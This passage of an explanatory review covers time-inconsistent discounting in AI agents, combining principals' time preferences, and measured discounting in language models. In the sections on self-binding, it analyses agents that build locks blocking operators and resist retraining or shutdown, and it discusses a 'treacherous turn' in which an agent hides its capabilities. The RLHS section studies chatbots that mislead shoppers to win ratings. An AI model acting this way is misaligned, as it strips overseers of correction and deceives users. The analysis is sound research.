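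Ko and Huh tested their method on a task where the agent divides its wealth between consumption and investment under hyperbolic discounting. They compared the learned policies with the known equilibrium over ten runs. Their method's average error in consumption was 0.0035, and the best alternative's was 0.064. For investment, the errors were about 0.00000006 and 0.041. The gain for consumption is a factor of about 18, although Ko and Huh describe the gain as several orders of magnitude. In another task, where k changed over time, their method's errors were between 0.006 and 0.008, compared with at least 0.1 for the alternatives.

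Part of this advantage comes from extra information. The weakest method in the consumption task, a general-purpose learner called PPO, did not use the simulator's equations. The Pontryagin-guided method needs a simulator or learned model that lets it trace the effect of small changes.

These results show that an engineer can compute equilibrium behavior in small, well-understood problems. In each case, the engineer supplies the discount function and sets up the game among the selves. Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent can play an equilibrium only if it knows exactly how its discount weights will change. A network that merely acts on hyperbolic values does not have this information built in.

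### Why a rational agent could be inconsistent

Miller and Yampolskiy argue that a capable agent need not treat its inconsistency as an error, because economists' definition of rationality doesn't require consistency over time. An agent is rational if it can compare any two options, ranks every option at least as high as itself, never ranks options in a circle, and acts to get what it ranks highest. The hyperbolic agent meets these conditions on both Monday and Tuesday, even if its ranking changes in between. Miller and Yampolskiy compare its successive selves to two people who want different things, which doesn't make either of them irrational.

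However, the definition applies to one moment at a time, so it doesn't rule out a series of choices that leaves every self worse off, as in the three-step example. A rational agent could therefore have good reason to want to get rid of its inconsistency.

Miller and Yampolskiy think an AGI could easily start out inconsistent. It might take its preferences from people, who are often inconsistent. They consider inconsistency almost certain if the AGI's preferences emerged unpredictably from its code, because most ways of discounting produce it. This second argument has the same weakness as arguments that count an agent's possible goals. Most discount functions may be inconsistent, but nobody has shown that training picks among them at random. Engineers nearly always train with a constant γ, which favors exponential discounting.

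Markets can also hide the inconsistency. Miller and Yampolskiy show that an agent that can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money exponentially, whatever its other preferences. If the agent can borrow at 1% a day on Tuesday, it can choose the 30 due on Wednesday and immediately borrow 29.70 against it, which is better than taking 16. The reversal disappears for money but remains for anything the agent can't trade, such as the reward signal in most training environments.

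### Would a hyperbolic agent make itself exponential?

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that an agent will usually protect its goals from change, because if they changed, it would do less to achieve its present ones. He allowed exceptions where a change improves how others behave. For example, an agent vulnerable to blackmail might give itself a visible dislike of giving in. Miller and Yampolskiy extend this exception to an agent whose preferences are inconsistent over time. Its later selves are in some sense other agents, so it may rewrite its preferences to make those selves cooperate.

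One argument is that the agent can't accept its later self's choices, because if it were content with how its later self will weigh rewards at two dates, it would already weigh them that way itself. This follows from what a preference is, but it shows only that the agent regards the later choice as a loss. Whether the agent does anything about the loss depends on what it would have to give up and what it is able to do.

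It is tempting to conclude that the agent would switch to exponential discounting. But the repair that Miller and Yampolskiy propose keeps the hyperbola. The agent gives a reward t days away the weight

1/(1 + t + m),

where m is the number of days since it rewrote its preferences. If it does this on Monday, then m = 1 on Tuesday, so it still values the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 10, and it waits.

By Monday's standard, the agent can do no better than to keep its hyperbolic discounting but measure every delay from Monday, the day of the rewrite, because its later selves will then carry out the plan that Monday's self likes best. Switching to exponential discounting could never be better by that standard, and it is often worse. With γ = 1/2, which matches the agent's impatience about the next day, the 16 would be worth 8 on Monday and the 30 only 7.5, so the agent would lock in the choice it wanted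 to avoid. A γ above 8/15 would preserve this plan but lead to worse choices elsewhere, since no single γ reproduces weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The difference grows at long delays. The hyperbolic agent gives a reward 100 days away about 1% of its full weight, while γ = 1/2 gives it almost none.

The rewrite replaces delay-based weights with date-based ones, so the agent also becomes more patient as m rises. The day of the rewrite determines which self's preferences prevail. An agent that can't change itself until Tuesday will take the 16 and then fix its weights from that day onwards. If rewriting takes effort now and brings a benefit later, an agent that hasn't foreseen its own reversals may keep putting it off, just as it puts off cleaning the room.

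Exponential discounting would be the natural choice for an agent that can't keep track of the date. The repair requires a reliable count of m, and without one the agent's weights can depend only on delay. Among such weights, only exponential ones are consistent, so the agent would have to use some γ or remain inconsistent.

### Six reasons to leave the preferences alone

Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an AGI might not rewrite its discounting, at least at first. The simplest is that it may be unable to, because its creators blocked changes to goals they believed were right.

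The agent may also not want to change its goals, which could include an aversion to changing them. Even without that aversion, it might rather live with a conflict between two goals than remove it. Miller and Yampolskiy compare this to wanting to marry a very charitable person while disliking that such people often put strangers before their family. Someone who could delete the dislike might still refuse, because they would no longer mind being neglected by a loved one.

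A rewrite is unnecessary if the agent can bind its later self in some other way. Besides locks and fines, Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that the agent might reduce its later self's intelligence and resources, or corrupt the information that self receives. The later self would know what its predecessor wanted and that its predecessor could think better, so it might follow the old instructions for fear of making a bad decision. This fails if the later self meets situations that the instructions don't cover, and a weakened agent may make serious mistakes.

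An agent under human control might also wait to change its preferences, because doing so would reveal that it can depart from the purposes its programmers gave it. Miller and Yampolskiy connect this with philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong enough. If an agent might wait for this reason, the fact that no one has seen it rewrite its preferences is poor evidence that it can't. But this reason assumes the agent is already planning against its programmers, so it can't explain where such plans come from.

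The two remaining reasons are more remote. An AGI racing to gather the resources of the universe might not spare the few nanoseconds a rewrite takes, because with every delay the expansion of space puts some resources permanently out of reach. The other reason is that the count m depends on an absolute measure of elapsed time, and under relativity there isn't one. An agent partly bound by its past self might travel near the speed of light, or close to a black hole, to change how much time has passed for it. A copy that returned from such a trip would have a different m from the copy that stayed, and would want different trade-offs.

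If operators pause one copy of a program for a month while another keeps running, and each copy counts only the steps it has run, the two will differ in patience when they next work together.

### Locks that also shut out people

An agent that guards its plans against its later self may end up guarding them against its overseers too. By its Monday valuation, the agent loses 2 if it takes the 16 on Tuesday, whether it does so because its discount weights have reset or because its operators have retrained it. On Monday, it would therefore give up as much as 2 to prevent either change.

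An agent that restricts its own future choices can also block its operators without intending to. Suppose it hands Tuesday's choice to a program that nobody can alter, purely to stop itself from taking a reward of 16 instead of waiting for 30. If the operators discover on Tuesday that waiting will injure someone, they can't stop the program either. If the agent had instead cut off its later self's access to information, that self might not even understand the operators' warning.

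A time-consistent agent can also resist correction. With γ = 0.9, the plan to wait is worth 24.3 on Monday and the 16 is worth 14.4, so this agent would give up as much as 9.9 in discounted reward to keep its operators from interfering. Hyperbolic discounting gives an agent another reason to build locks, which applies even when it expects no interference. Operators who find such a lock may be unable to tell whether the agent built it for self-control or to keep them out.

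The best reply is that an agent needs both foresight and a way to bind itself to do any of this. A naive agent believes it will keep to its plan, so it sees no need to bind itself. An agent that has foresight but can't bind itself can only adjust its present choice. An agent with neither changes its mind as time passes, which could even help its overseers. Suppose that on Monday a naive agent plans to refuse a shutdown on Tuesday so that it can collect a reward of 30 on Wednesday. If the operators offer it a reward of 16 on Tuesday for accepting, it accepts, because by then it prefers 16 immediately to 30 a day later.

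This reply is convincing for present hyperbolic agents such as the one that Fedus and colleagues trained on Atari, which can only choose moves in a game. It is less reassuring about agents that can write code, sign contracts or hand work to other programs, because they can use any of these to bind their later choices. Vacillation is also a poor form of safety, since an agent that is easy to correct can still leave a flood barrier broken by putting off the repair every year.

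Designers can remove the motive for self-binding by attaching the discount weights to calendar dates, rather than to delays from the present, before the agent runs. Its later selves will then apply the same weights, so it has no reason to constrain them, though it may still have reason to protect its plans from people.

So far, the evidence for self-binding in artificial agents is theoretical. In 2019, Miller and Yampolskiy knew of no work that modeled an agent with inconsistent preferences that could give something up to make them consistent. The experiments by Ko and Huh and by Guo and colleagues measure how closely a learned policy matches an equilibrium. Their tasks give the agent no commitment device and no way to rewrite its weights.

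A direct test could resemble the pigeon experiment, in which the birds could peck a key to prevent themselves from later switching to the smaller meal. On Monday, experimenters would offer a trained agent a lock on Tuesday's choice, varying how much reward it must give up in exchange. A naive hyperbolic agent and a patient exponential agent should both refuse to give up any reward. A hyperbolic agent with foresight should accept the lock whenever it must give up less than 2. The experimenters could then add an operator who sometimes needs to change Tuesday's choice, and see whether the agent still accepts a lock that prevents the operator from changing it.

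## Whose time preferences an aligned agent should follow

Designers can stop an agent from reversing its own plans by fixing its discount weights to calendar dates, but they still have to choose the weights. The obvious source is the people the agent serves, but one person's preferences may change between Monday and Tuesday, and different people may differ in patience even if none of them ever changes their mind.

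### Learning from someone who gives in

An agent can learn what a person values by watching what they choose. The usual method, inverse reinforcement learning, searches for rewards that would make the person's behavior nearly optimal and treats any remaining mistakes as random. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, object that human mistakes are often systematic. If someone smokes every day but wishes to quit, the agent may conclude from their choices that they value smoking.

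In their main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut store on the way and goes in. Hyperbolic discounting explains this, whereas a simple wish for a donut doesn't, because another branch of the store was closer to her starting point. Suppose a donut is worth 16 to Alice and a café meal 30, the café is one step beyond the store, and k = 1. Her choice is the same as in the Monday and Tuesday example, so she walks towards the café until she reaches the store's door, and then stops for a donut.

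If Alice is naive and makes no random errors, her walk shows that she values the café meal more than the donut, but not how impatient she is. She takes this walk whenever the café meal is worth between (1+2k)/(1+k) and 1+k times as much as the donut. The lower limit is above 1 for every positive k, so she must value the café meal more. But a ratio of 1.95 fits both k = 1 and k = 10.

Evans and colleagues built a learner that weighs many explanations of why a person walked to a particular restaurant. Each explanation combines how much the person values each restaurant, what they believe about the restaurants, how strongly they discount the future, how much random error they make and whether they foresee their own preference reversals. In one test, the person ate donuts in two of three episodes and, in the other, took a long route to the café that avoided the donut store. The learner assigned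 a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. A learner that ignored time inconsistency inferred that the person prefers donuts, and had to treat the café visit as an error.

When Evans and colleagues showed the same episodes to 50 people, 54% (±7 points) thought the person preferred the café, which is close to an even split. This is good evidence that counting choices is not enough to infer a preference, but it doesn't show that anyone can reliably recover one from three walks. Background information also matters. People who had already seen Alice choose the café twice rated temptation as the best explanation for her stop at the donut store. Without that history, people more often guessed that she didn't know the nearer branch was open, or that she liked the farther one better.

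In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Schultheis and colleagues assume that the observer already knows the rewards and infer the discount function from the moments when a person switches from one action to another. The two actions must be worth the same at such a moment, so the method searches for the discount function that brings their values closest together.

Their investor, who faces a hazard of 3/(1+t), switches from spending to investing at about t = 3 if interest is 50%. But a hazard of 4/(3+t) would produce a switch at the same time. The observer could tell the two apart by watching the investor again at 25% interest, when the switch would come at t = 7 under the first hazard and t = 9 under the second. A mistake about the rewards is harder to detect. If spending is worth twice as much to the investor as the observer assumes, a hazard of only 2/(1+t) explains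 the switch at t = 3, and the observer overestimates the hazard by half.

Schultheis and colleagues tested the method only on simulated choices, with noise added to the switching times. The search mostly moved towards the correct parameters. With real people, an observer rarely knows the rewards in advance, so they would need other evidence about them, such as what the person says they want.

### The plan or the choice

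Suppose the agent has correctly learned that Alice plans to eat at the café but gives in at the donut store. It still has to decide whether to help her reach the café or buy her the donut. Evans and colleagues assume, rather than show, that her undiscounted values are her real preferences, which favors the café.

One argument for following the plan is that Alice made it when neither meal was within reach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes how a series of choices can badly serve a person's large-scale, ongoing concerns even while the person still has them. A smoker may have a reason for each cigarette and still not want the resulting illness. But this argument applies only to people with lasting concerns. The encyclopedia mentions people so fragmented over time that they have none, and they have no special reason to follow an earlier plan.

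One argument for following the momentary choice is that Alice's choice at the door is as much hers as the plan she made at home, and she may know more by then. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, a person with noisy foresight makes the same reversal because they see the options more clearly as they get closer. An agent that held this person to the plan would be enforcing a choice they made with less information.

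*Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) makes the choice between a person's earlier and later preferences depend on why they changed. If the person gave in to temptation, the earlier preferences seem the better measure of their welfare. If illness or parenthood changed their circumstances, the later ones do. This is more useful to an agent than a general rule because the agent can look for evidence of why the preferences changed. A person who takes a long route to avoid the donut store accepts a longer walk to protect their plan, which someone who merely expects better information later would not do. Alice's walk provides no such evidence, but an agent could offer her the longer route before she sets out and leave her free to refuse.

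Armstrong's post *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* shows why honoring a person's plan can still go wrong. The person in the model wants a short-term reward, such as the pleasure of food, and a long-term reward, but discounts the short-term one much faster. Both discounts restart at every turn, so immediate pleasures keep disrupting long-term plans. Armstrong considers several ways to make this person consistent.

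An aligned agent could freeze the weights the person has now. Suppose the discount factor is 0.5 for pleasure and 0.99 for the long-term reward. After ten turns, pleasure has about a thousandth of its original weight relative to the long-term reward, so the person has in effect given it up. The agent could instead discount both rewards at the same rate. With a factor of 0.99 for both, a steady pleasure of 1 per turn is worth 100 instead of 2, and it dominates plans in which it used to matter little. A third option is to choose new weights by their consequences, so that the person gets roughly the same mix of pleasure and long-term reward as before, but more efficiently.

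A commenter on the post argues that freezing is correct by definition, since an agent that designs a successor should give it the rewards the agent has now. Miller and Yampolskiy's hyperbolic agent rewrites itself for the same reason. But an outside helper has no such present moment to start from, and freezing Alice's weights when she is at the door would commit her to different trade-offs from freezing them when she is at home. Preserving the existing mix avoids this problem, but it relies on people finding their own habits acceptable, and it would preserve the habit of a smoker who wants to quit. The post allows for this by letting people decide which of their pleasures to keep and which to give up.

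### Ratings that come too soon

Companies train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the chatbot's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. People make most of these judgments right after the conversation, before anyone knows how the advice turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this timing rewards a chatbot for raising people's hopes. For example, a shopper may rate a conversation highly because the chatbot says a television has 8K resolution, and find out that it doesn't after buying it.

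Liang and colleagues instead propose showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they give a rating. In the shopping task, a language model played the customer, chose a product, found out whether it met the customer's requirement, and then rated the chatbot. Liang and colleagues argue that this helps even if the simulation is inaccurate, because the chatbot's claims don't affect what the product does in the simulation. The chatbot therefore gains nothing by creating false hopes.

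In a test of the trained chatbots, 200 people each had to find a product that met a given requirement. Half talked to a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half to one trained on hindsight feedback. Buying nothing scored 0, buying an unsuitable product scored −1, and buying a suitable one scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. Everyone rated the chatbot, and then buyers learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone then rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

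| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings were almost the same, so a company that looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer either one. But the people advised by the first chatbot did worse on average than if they had bought nothing, and their immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with how well they did.

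These differences are large and come from real people, but the training feedback came from a language model. The task was also a simulated shop in which the outcome arrived within minutes, so the results are weaker evidence about advice whose effects take years, such as pension advice. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a single simulated outcome may not capture long chains of causes.

The harm in this study also doesn't depend on impatience. A shopper who gave full weight to the future would still rate the first chatbot highly because they believed the false claim, so correcting people's discount rates would not fix the problem.

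MONA, the method from Farquhar and colleagues, rewards an agent based on an overseer's predictions, because an agent that learns from real outcomes may find ways to manipulate them. An agent may also manipulate an evaluator's prediction, so hindsight feedback, from Liang and colleagues, replaces that prediction with a simulated outcome. Simulating the outcome separately from the conversation partly avoids both problems. But a chatbot trained this way still influences what the customer buys, so it could learn to recommend products whose faults appear only after the simulation ends.

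### Two principals with different patience

Many agents will serve more than one person. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, cite an estimate from Canadian data that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect to live about 50% longer than her husband. The couple may reasonably disagree about how much to save, even if each person's preferences are consistent over time.

Suppose an agent serves two people who receive the same rewards. One discounts with γ = 0.9 and the other with γ = 0.99, and the agent gives them equal weight at the start. The group's weight for a reward t steps away is the average of 0.9^t and 0.99^t. As the delay grows, the impatient person's share of that weight falls and the group's one-step discount factor rises, as the table shows.

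| Delay t | Impatient person's share | Group's one-step factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.945 |
| 10 | 28% | 0.965 |
| 20 | 13% | 0.978 |
| 50 | 0.8% | 0.989 |

Jackson and Yariv note that a group whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 discounts hyperbolically. The mathematics is the same as for a mixture of possible hazards, but the agent can't treat the two people as rival hypotheses and learn which one is correct.

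If the agent keeps its original weights, it stays consistent, but by step 50 it acts almost entirely for the patient person. If it resets the weights to equal at every step, both people keep their influence, but the agent becomes inconsistent. Suppose it can deliver 100 at step 50 or 103 at step 51. At the start, the discount factor between those two steps is 0.989, so the 103 counts as 101.9 and the agent plans to wait. At step 50, with the weights equal again, the factor is 0.945, so the 103 counts as only 97.3 and the agent takes the 100. The agent reverses its choice even though the impatient person always preferred the 100 and the patient person always preferred the 103.

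Jackson and Yariv conclude that such reversals are unavoidable. They prove that if the members of a group differ in patience, any time-consistent way of combining their preferences that respects unanimous choices must follow one member and ignore the others. Majority voting doesn't solve the problem, because it can produce cycles in which the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In their laboratory experiments, participants chose rewards for other people whose discount factors differed. Three quarters of the participants were present-biased, as the theory predicts, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent.

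Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that this result depends on a hidden assumption. Jackson and Yariv require the group to rank future rewards in the same way at every date, which rules out weights that change with time. Without that requirement, a group can be consistent and still take account of everyone. If person i starts with weight wᵢ, the group is time-consistent exactly when the weight at step t is proportional to

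wᵢ · γᵢ^t.

The laboratory experiments don't settle the disagreement, because participants made only single choices and never returned to a plan to decide whether to keep it. Millner and Heal also point to a study by Adams and others, in which weights that shift over time explained household spending much better than constant ones.

Millner and Heal's example of two sisters suggests that the shift is fair to the impatient person, even though it may not look that way. Ada and Bertha inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada spends most of hers in ten years, while Bertha saves. A planner who resets the weights when they are 70 would give Ada some of Bertha's savings to make their holdings equal again. Most people would object, since Ada has already benefited from spending early.

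The same reasoning supports an agent that shifts its weights between fixed principals, provided that the impatient one got more of what they wanted at the start. It doesn't apply to someone who becomes a principal later. A child who joins the household at step 50 had no part in the early spending, and needs a weight that doesn't come from the original agreement.

### One extra number for each principal

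Most reinforcement learning agents use Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) proves that such rewards can't satisfactorily combine the preferences of principals with different discount factors.

Pitis starts from a few conditions. The principals and the agent must each rank uncertain prospects by expected value. The agent must rank tomorrow's plans the same way today as it will tomorrow. If every principal is indifferent between two plans, the agent must be indifferent too. The method must work for any combination of such principals and give each of them some influence.

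By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the agent's value must then be a weighted sum of the principals' values, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, apart from a constant. If the weights stay fixed, the agent needs a single discount factor g for which

g · (w₁V₁ + w₂V₂) = w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂,

where V₁ and V₂ are tomorrow's values. Compare two plans that the second principal values equally. They differ only in V₁, so g must equal γ₁. Two plans that the first principal values equally show in the same way that g must equal γ₂. Both can hold only if the principals have the same discount factor.

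Pitis illustrates the problem with one agent that has two objectives. Work gives a reward of 0.3 per step with a discount factor of 0.9, while play gives 0.5 with a factor of 0.5.

| Plan | Value at the first step |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays once, intending to work from then on. At the next step it faces the same table, so it plays again and ends up with the worst plan of the four.

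The remedy is to have the agent remember one number for each objective and multiply it by that objective's discount factor at every step. After one step, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Working from now on is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while playing once more first is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent goes to work as planned. Millner and Heal derive the same shifting weights. This takes little memory, since the agent doesn't need to store its whole history. But the theorem doesn't determine the agent's own discount factor, and Pitis regards that choice as an ethical question.

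Pitis also doubts that full consistency is desirable over long periods, because the preferences at the first step then determine everything that follows. He proposes "historical discounting", in which the agent mixes its inherited weights with the principals' present ones. A number η between 0 and 1 sets the share of inherited weights. In his example, the principal's taste shifts over the first ten steps from immediate play to a little play every ten steps.

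| η | What the agent does | Value by the first step's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

With η = 0.9, the first step loses only 3% of its best possible value, and the agent still adapts to the new taste. The loss is small because the distant future has so little weight at the first step. If the early principals were more patient, they would lose more when the agent abandoned their plan. The example also gives the agent no way to determine whether it should follow a change in taste, which was the difficulty with Alice.

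### Discounting across generations

People who are not yet born can't give feedback or object to a plan. Millner and Heal imagine a country that discovers enough oil to provide income for generations. In each period, the living citizens decide how much to extract, and some care more about their descendants than others do. Millner and Heal think each generation will probably weigh its own members' opinions afresh, and so may overturn the previous generation's plan. They offer this as a description of politics and don't endorse it. An ethical planner would instead add up everyone's lifetime welfare, whenever they are born, and set aside the living citizens' opinions about how much the future matters. An agent that serves only the living would therefore extract a different amount of oil than an agent that serves all generations.

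Economists have mostly used the interest rate to decide how much weight to give distant generations. Nobody knows what return investments will earn in future centuries, so Weitzman (1998) argues in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* that a planner should average the discount weights implied by the possible rates, not the rates themselves. Suppose the long-run rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. The table compares the average weight with the weight at the average rate of 4%, using continuous compounding.

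| Years ahead | Average weight | Constant rate that gives this weight | Weight at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 3.6% | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 1.7% | 0.018 |
| 400 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.0000001 |

After a century, the 7% case contributes almost nothing to the average, so the effective rate falls towards 1%. Weitzman proved that the effective rate always approaches the lowest of the possible rates, however many there are.

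*How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (Gollier and Weitzman, 2009) reconciles Weitzman's method with a similar argument that seems to prove the opposite. Over 100 years, a dollar grows to $2.72 at 1% and to $1,097 at 7%, which averages $550. A planner might therefore require a project to return more than $550 for every dollar spent, while the required return under Weitzman's method is only $5.42. But if investments earn 7% for a century, people will be so rich that an extra dollar hardly matters to them. Once the planner allows for this, the two methods agree, and the discount rate declines towards its lowest possible value. When welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, the required return is exactly Weitzman's $5.42. The result assumes that the uncertain return, once revealed, is permanent.

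A government can apply a declining rate inconsistently. Today's schedule puts the rate between years 100 and 101 in the example at about 1%, so a project that costs 100 in the first of those years and returns 102 in the next looks worthwhile. If officials restart the schedule in year 100, they will use a rate of about 4% and cancel the project. Cancelling would be right if they had learned by then that the true rate was 7%, but if they had learned nothing, it would be the same mistake an agent makes when it resets its weights.

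These choices have large effects on policy. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, reports that the US government's estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide was $7 or less in Trump's first term and $190 under Biden, and attributes much of the difference to discount rates. *328. Weitzman discounting* (2019), an economist's post on appraisal methods, recommends declining rates for projects whose effects last 100 years or more, along with ways to represent the other uncertainties. An appraisal that gets the size of the damage wrong will still be wrong with a better discount rate.

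### Money, welfare and reward

Weitzman's argument is mainly about money, and discounting money is compatible with giving future welfare full weight. Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year and welfare rises with its logarithm. In 100 years people will be about 7.4 times richer, so losing a dollar will hurt them 1/7.4 as much as it would today. A planner who cares equally about both generations should therefore discount money by 2% a year. The planner should not discount the pain of a broken leg, because it will hurt just as much when people are richer.

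Discounting welfare itself needs a separate justification. The case against it is that a person's pain matters just as much whenever it occurs. The chance that humanity will die out first would still justify a small discount, but only to account for doubt about whether that person will exist.

If every generation gets full weight and the generations never end, total welfare can be infinite, and a planner who maximizes the average instead may ignore the people alive now. In Pitis's example, such a planner would work forever and never play, even though playing once at the start helps the first generation and harms nobody. Pitis cites proofs that no rule can always approve improvements of this kind and also treat every generation equally. Allowing for uncertainty about the right discount rate for welfare isn't an easy compromise, because in the climate model of *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed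 Climate Dynamics, and Discounting*, even a tiny probability that this rate is close to zero can make the expected harm grow without limit.

An agent's γ is different again, because engineers may choose it to keep training stable rather than to reflect anyone's wealth or welfare. Taking γ from market interest rates can also be a mistake. A reward that measures welfare by the logarithm of consumption already reflects that richer people lose less welfare from a lost dollar. Applying the 2% again through γ would count economic growth twice and shrink the dollar's weight from 0.14 to 0.018.

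The agent's discount factor doesn't have to match the one its principals would choose for themselves or their descendants. With MONA, for example, γ is 0 and the principals' time preferences enter through the overseer's judgment, so the overseer has to decide how much weight to give later generations.

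## What time preferences language models show

People already use language models to negotiate for them and advise them on saving and investing, as Buchanan and Foster (2026) note in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. These models may weigh the future in a way that none of their principals chose. Some researchers report that larger models discount hyperbolically, as people seem to. But most of the evidence comes from models' answers to hypothetical questions about money, and different tests give conflicting results.

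### Discounting by the token

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token counts as one step in reinforcement learning. The overview *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1, and *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) also calls this common practice. In many setups, the model receives a single reward at the end, for example for a correct solution. Because every answer ends, the return stays finite without discounting.

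For an answer of T tokens, the final reward has a weight of γ^(T−1) at the first token. With γ = 0.999, that weight is about 0.37 for a 1,000-token answer and 0.14 for a 2,000-token answer. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) explains that developers choose γ = 1 to avoid penalizing long answers.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deliberately uses discounting to penalize long answers. On average, models trained with γ below 1 were as accurate as undiscounted ones and gave shorter answers. However, for each model and dataset, the paper reports only the discounted setting that gave the shortest answers among those that matched the undiscounted run's accuracy in training. The result shows that some discounting can leave accuracy intact, but a badly chosen γ could still reduce it.

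Training can favor short answers even when γ is 1. In one setup from *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a correct answer received a reward close to 2 if it was very short and 1 if it reached the limit of 14,336 tokens. A γ of about 0.99995 would also halve the reward over that length. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) sets γ to 1 but subtracts a small penalty at each token for departing from the original model, so longer answers tend to receive less reward. It also sets a second factor, λ, to 0.95, which affects only how the algorithm estimates each token's contribution and does not discount the final reward.

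These models therefore train with something close to Lattimore and Hutter's fixed lifetime. Consequences after the answer affect training only if whoever grades the answer takes them into account.

The discount factor γ in a language model's training also applies per token, not per day. The date of a payment is part of the question's text, so training with γ = 1 doesn't make a model indifferent between $100 today and $100 next year. If a model's answers about money show hyperbolic discounting, it probably learned this from human writing or from people's ratings.

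### A hyperbola for GPT-4o

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay of n months, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the choices to find the indifference point M(n), the multiple of $1,000 at which the model was equally likely to choose either option. The weight of money n months away is 1/M(n). For example, a model indifferent between $1,000 now and $2,000 in a year gives money a year away a weight of 1/2.

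Mazeika and colleagues then fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to these weights and compared the average error of each. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the hyperbola followed the data closely and the exponential curve fitted poorly. As models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose, the hyperbola's error fell and the exponential curve's error grew. They chart these errors but don't give a value for k in their discussion of the result. They left out models whose answers produced no consistent curve, so the trend may not hold for language models in general.

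The hyperbolic pattern might reflect how the models do arithmetic more than how patient they are. Under hyperbolic discounting, M(n) = 1 + kn, which is the formula for simple interest, while under exponential discounting M(n) grows like compound interest. At 5% a month, simple interest turns $1,000 into $4,000 after 60 months, and compound interest turns it into about $18,700. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't write out a calculation and may have just added a fixed amount for each month of delay. More capable models should be better at compounding, which counts against this explanation, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

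### Shape and steepness

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that hyperbolic discounting "implies these models place considerable weight on future value". This doesn't follow from the shape of the curve alone, because a hyperbola with a large k can fall almost to zero before its decline becomes slow.

| Discounting, per month | Weight after 1 month | After 12 months | After 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
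| Hyperbolic, k = 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.893 | 0.625 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.455 | 0.143 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 0.500 | 0.077 | 0.016 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.886 | 0.547 |

A model with k = 1 gives future rewards less weight than an exponential model with γ = 0.99 for delays of up to almost 54 years. The experiment covers delays of up to five years, and it can measure steep discounting only over a shorter period. The later sum is at most 30 times the earlier one, so the test can't measure weights below 1/30, which a model with k = 1 reaches after 29 months.

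All the answers come from a single point in time, as in the human experiments that Halevy described, so the curve also can't show whether a model's choices would change later.

### More or less patient than people

*LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) also fitted hyperbolic curves, using sums of up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years. Every model tested discounted the future more steeply than people do. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices and found that models discounted less steeply than people, with a discount rate k below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people.

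The two studies used different models and questions, and there is no single human discount rate to compare the models with. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people discount large sums less steeply than small ones and become less impatient over longer delays. A model can therefore seem more patient than one group of people and less patient than another.

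Even k = 0.005 per day is steep compared with bank interest rates, since it gives money a year away a weight of only 0.35. *EconEvals* (2025) found much lower rates by asking 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. It asked every question 20 times, swapped the order of the options half the time, and calculated the annual interest rate that best matched the answers. The table lists some of the results. The reliability score is 1 if a model always chooses as its best-fitting rate implies, and the last column assumes that this rate stays constant for ten years.

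| Model | Implied annual rate | Reliability | Weight of money ten years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 0.95 | 0.68 |
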